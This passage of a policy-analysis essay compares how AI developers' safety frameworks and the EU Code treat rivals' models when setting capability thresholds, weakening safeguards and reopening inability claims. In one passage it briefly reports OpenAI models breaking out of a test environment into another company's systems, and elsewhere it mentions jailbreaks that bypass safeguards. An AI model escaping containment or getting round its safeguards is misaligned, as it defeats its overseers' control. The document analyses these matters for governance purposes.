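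Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release was a clear jump. In cybersecurity, the baseline has moved quickly. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks. A developer that compared a new model with Kimi K3 could find the same small marginal risk that OpenAI found for gpt-oss, even though the new model would be far more dangerous than gpt-oss.

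## What company policies and the EU code allow when a rival crosses a threshold

Suppose developer A's retest had gone the other way, and its model had solved 25 of the 50 industrial-control tasks. A would have to withdraw its inability claim and add the safeguards it promised for models above its threshold. B's release would have exposed this problem, but it would also have given A a reason not to fix it. B's model is already on the internet, where anyone can remove its safeguards, so A's managers may question whether their own would do any good.

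Several AI companies have written rules for when a rival's model crosses a capability threshold. Such rules can lighten A's obligations by moving the threshold so that A's model no longer counts as dangerous, or by keeping the threshold but letting A weaken the safeguards required above it. They can also add to A's obligations by requiring A to reopen its claim that its model is below the threshold.

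### Thresholds that depend on what else is available

Under Meta's first policy on dangerous capabilities, from February 2025, whether a model reached the most serious level could depend on rivals' models. Williams and colleagues, who reviewed company policies that October, quote the test for that level: a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this test excludes any model with an equally capable rival. If two companies' models could each help an attacker disable a power grid, the attack would not depend on either one in particular, so neither would reach that level. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

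Meta has since changed the wording. Under the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Two models can both do that, so B's release no longer automatically takes A's model below the threshold. Rivals may still matter a little, because Meta defines its thresholds for weapons by the "uplift" a model provides, which depends on what the attacker already has.

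Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, explicitly including the open-weight models then available, when deciding whether the model had reached a dangerous level. Each strong open-weight release would therefore make it harder for a Microsoft model to count as dangerous. Amazon's framework of the same month compared models with "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other AI models.

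OpenAI and Anthropic tie some of their thresholds to a fixed date. For the "High" level in biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives novices with what they could get from the tools of 2021, so no later model can raise the baseline. The cyber threshold is less firmly fixed, because one sign of a High model is that it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If an open-weight model had already removed those bottlenecks, a developer could argue that its own model did not remove any, though OpenAI has not made that argument.

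Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, sets a threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold stays the same no matter how many rivals cross it.

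The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai in 2026 takes another approach. It sets fixed red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning, but the set of models it covers changes. Tse and colleagues apply it only to open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the current frontier, because they don't want to burden the rest of the open-weight community. How many precautions a release needs therefore depends on how far it trails the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the frontier in late 2026. A model with the same abilities will probably be far behind the frontier in 2028 and so outside the framework, but it will be just as useful to an attacker unless defenses have improved.

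For the models it does cover, the framework is stricter than a policy for closed models would be. Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for action before an open release because developers can't recall published weights.

### Weakening safeguards above the threshold

OpenAI has the most explicit rule on weakening safeguards. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical (the level above High) capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that field. To do so, it must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

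If A had the same rule, the promise to stay more protective than B would require very little of it. Users can remove every safeguard from B's open-weight model, so a filter that stopped one harmful request in ten would be enough. Nearly all of the rule's protection would have to come from the condition about overall risk, but OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase. In the earlier invented example, where 60% of attackers could switch to B's model, an unguarded and capable model from A would raise successful attacks from 12.8 to 15 a year. A could call that 17% increase small, though a water company would probably disagree.

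It is also hard to confirm what a rival has done, at least for closed models. Williams and colleagues note that a company may overestimate a rival's capabilities because it relies on incomplete or exaggerated announcements. It may also underestimate the rival's safeguards, since developers keep some of them secret. Both errors favor weaker safeguards, as does competitive pressure. Developers can be unsure even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

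Google DeepMind's rule concerns security against theft of a model's weights. Its September 2025 framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced, allows lower security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The February version, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it that summer, limited the comparison to widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September wording lacks this condition, so a rival's model could justify lower security at Google even after someone had used it to do serious harm. Google DeepMind also removed a sentence that had made its adoption of the whole framework depend on what other organizations did. It updated its announcement in April 2026, so the wording may have changed again.

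The EU's Code of Practice has a comparable security exemption. Under Commitment 6, signatories need not protect a model from theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption does not apply to filters, monitoring and other safety measures, which fall under Commitment 5. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether a signatory may use a competitor's model as its baseline under Commitment 5.

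This exemption can go wrong in the same way as an inability claim. A's model solved 9 tasks at its actual retest and B's solved 31, so A might conclude that its model is inferior and guard the weights less closely. If A's testers had missed an ability, thieves could steal a model better than B's. A's model might also be worse at cyberattacks but better at biology. A should therefore compare the two models in every dangerous field before using the exemption, and shouldn't use it during a retest.

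### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic's rule on rivals has changed more than anyone else's. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it greatly relaxed this condition, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

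In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy started from a high level of future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did less. The new one starts from a lower level, which Anthropic raises if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and it turned a demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by governments, into a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

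Version 3.4 keeps this structure. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever rivals do. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that must analyze the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. If a model poses significant absolute risk, Anthropic has to acknowledge this even when the model adds little to what other developers' models already do.

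More rules apply when Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and defends its own decision to go ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little. It must then:

- describe how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors';
- explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment;
- set out the benefits of keeping its models or developing better ones;
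- report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the rival it cites. Its rule mostly sets who has to agree and what they have to publish. That makes it harder for the company to quietly use a rival as an excuse, but a board convinced by the argument could approve almost any level of risk.

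An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, delaying if it has to. More generally, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

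The word "all" weakens the promise to match careful competitors, because one careless developer would release Anthropic from it. One secretive developer would too, since Anthropic would lack strong evidence about it. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies, but says it would strongly consider pausing even then.

### Whether any developer has used these rules

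No developer is publicly known to have weakened an existing safeguard because of a rival's model. OpenAI has promised to announce it if it does, so the public would probably know if it had.

A rival had arguably crossed such a threshold by September 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. The model could build complete exploits, and simple techniques could bypass its safeguards. That same month, OpenAI was strengthening its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to improve its protections. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), the new model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model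 two days later, added that OpenAI would monitor all outside use of the model with tools for misaligned behavior, which would take significant computing power.

OpenAI judged the model by the Preparedness Framework in both announcements, so the 2025 rules, including the one about rivals, still seem to be in force. But OpenAI plans to change them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

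Rivals have had more influence on what companies promise and release than on the safeguards they already have. The comparison with other open-weight models helped persuade OpenAI to publish gpt-oss, but OpenAI had judged that model to be below its High capability threshold, so there were no required safeguards to weaken. Anthropic's rewritten policy reduced what the company may have to do in future but did not change its existing protections. Developers also have a legal reason to keep existing safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a company that recognized a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

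### What would reopen an inability claim

None of these policies plainly requires a developer to retest its model because a comparable rival has shown a dangerous ability.

Meta comes closest among the companies. For each new model, it picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other developers', based on expected capabilities, planned use and computing needs. It tests those models and publishes the results. During development, it compares the new model with what it expects from the reference class and uses these checks to trigger further evaluation. A developer that did this with B's model in the class would see immediately that a score of 4 out of 50 was strangely low.

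Meta does not specify how far a model has to depart from expectations, or whether an unexpectedly low score counts as well as a high one. It promises that after release it will promptly update its published report if a change in circumstances materially alters the risk assessment. Its examples are a major incident involving the model and a release that lets the model do more, such as publishing its weights. A rival's success could qualify, but Meta would decide whether it did.

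OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do. It watches for better elicitation methods and reassesses its tests "as needed". If B's testers had succeeded through a new method, OpenAI would have a reason to try it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI, OpenAI also promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A's condition about comparable models would easily qualify as one of these.

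Anthropic publishes extra risk analyses between its regular reports in response to more capable or riskier models of its own, so a rival's result might not be covered until the next regular report, up to six months later. That report may still not address a claim about industrial control software, because none of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks.

The EU Code's duty to update a Model Report comes closest to a binding rule. But as with Meta, the developer decides whether a rival's score triggers an update, unless the developer has listed such a score in advance.

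In the table, a dash means that no such rule is known.

| Policy | Can a rival's model move the threshold? | Can it weaken safeguards? | Does it reopen an inability claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not in biology, where the baseline is 2021 | Yes, on stated conditions | Only if OpenAI sees a need |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | Not current protections against chemical and biological misuse; it can help justify going ahead despite high risk | — |
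| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | — | Yes, for security | — |
| Meta, 2026 | Less than in 2025 | — | Possibly, through the reference class |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes | — | — |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai, 2026 | It can move a model out of scope | — | — |
| EU Code, July 2025 | — | Yes, for security | Possibly, through report updates |

Companies have thus been more specific about when a rival's model may reduce their obligations than about when it should make them doubt their own tests. To correct much of this, a developer that cites a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards should also have to treat that model as comparable when it reviews its claims about what its own model cannot do, unless the rival's model is clearly stronger in general ability. If A cited B's 31 tasks to justify weaker safeguards, it would then also have to treat them as a sign that its own tests may have missed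 something.

### Fixed and moving baselines

These differences stem from a dispute about what to compare a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

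The main objection to a moving baseline is that small increases add up, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a rule allows each new release to raise the overall risk by 10% over the level just before it. If the level starts at 100, the first release may take it to 110 and the second to 121. The tenth may take it to

100 × 1.1¹⁰ = 259,

about 2.6 times where it began. With five developers that each release two models a year, this would take one year, and every one of them could truthfully report an increase of only 10%. Measured against the original 100, the rise is obvious. A fixed limit of 150 would have stopped the fifth release, which takes the level to 161. (All of these figures are invented.) The International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that small increases can compound.

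A smaller allowance of about 4% per release would in theory keep risk under 150 after ten releases, but nobody can measure risk that precisely. When AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on one simulated network, the plausible range for each model's success rate was more than 50 percentage points wide. A developer that wanted to stay within 4% could almost always interpret its results as doing so.

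The fixed baseline has faults too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. It shows how far risk has risen, but not what any one developer can do about it. In the example, stopping only the tenth release would leave the level at 236, so the tenth developer could fairly complain of being blamed for the other nine.

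The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether a filter is worth adding needs to know what it would prevent, given the models attackers already have, while judging whether the total risk is tolerable requires a fixed baseline. Developers can report both, and Anthropic's requirement to acknowledge absolute risk partly achieves this. But outside a few legal duties, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

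Standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues worry about a race to the bottom, in which one developer drops its safeguards and the rest follow to avoid losing business. Suppose four companies' safeguards each stop 90% of attempted misuse, and a fifth company releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. If the other four weaken theirs to 55%, the share of attempts that gets past them rises from 10% to 45%, yet all four could still correctly claim to be more protective than the fifth.

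Comparison with competitors need not loosen safety rules. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but it can only make the rules stricter. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards is closer to the transport rule, while OpenAI's clause is closer to the airline's argument. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. This would work like the transport rule only if the standard never fell.

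### If only one developer holds back

Developers reply that holding back alone could make things worse. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers' models together. If one company paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The company that paused would also be unable to do safety research on the best models or influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

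Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. They add that the old policy could have made inability claims less reliable. Crossing a threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Such an incentive puts pressure on a company's testers to find that a model is below the threshold. On this view, a weaker commitment may produce more honest test results, and Williams and Freund on balance prefer candor about the limits to commitments that nobody will follow. They are still concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

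The collective-action argument applies much more strongly to some safeguards than to others. A company that paused for a year could lose its place among the leading developers. A filter for questions about dangerous viruses uses some computing power and annoys some biologists, but no company will lose its place because of it. The argument therefore supports caution about promising long pauses, but gives little support to removing a filter because a rival has none.

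In the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It described the cost as great, yet it released its most capable model in early September. A leading developer can evidently withstand stopping for weeks by itself, but nobody has tried stopping for many months.

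The collective-action argument also has the problem of the five asbestos mines, because each developer's marginal contribution can look small when all of them are reckless. *Marginal risk is BS*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives an example with three developers and an independent 80% chance for each. If this is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, compared with 96% for two developers. Each developer could say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although it would create an 80% chance of catastrophe on its own. One participant replies that developers don't justify their work this way, and that they build advanced AI because they think their involvement improves the odds. A small marginal risk doesn't establish that claim, so a developer that relies on it has to show what good its involvement does.

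If this is a collective action problem, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation than it does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes "pacing the frontier" through cooperation among developers and government measures that change developers' incentives and help monitor their conduct. Until such rules exist, each company decides for itself how much its competitors' behavior excuses its own.

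These allowances don't justify delaying a retest. A developer can find out what its own model can do without falling behind its rivals, and it needs to know this before it can argue that its safeguards would make no difference.
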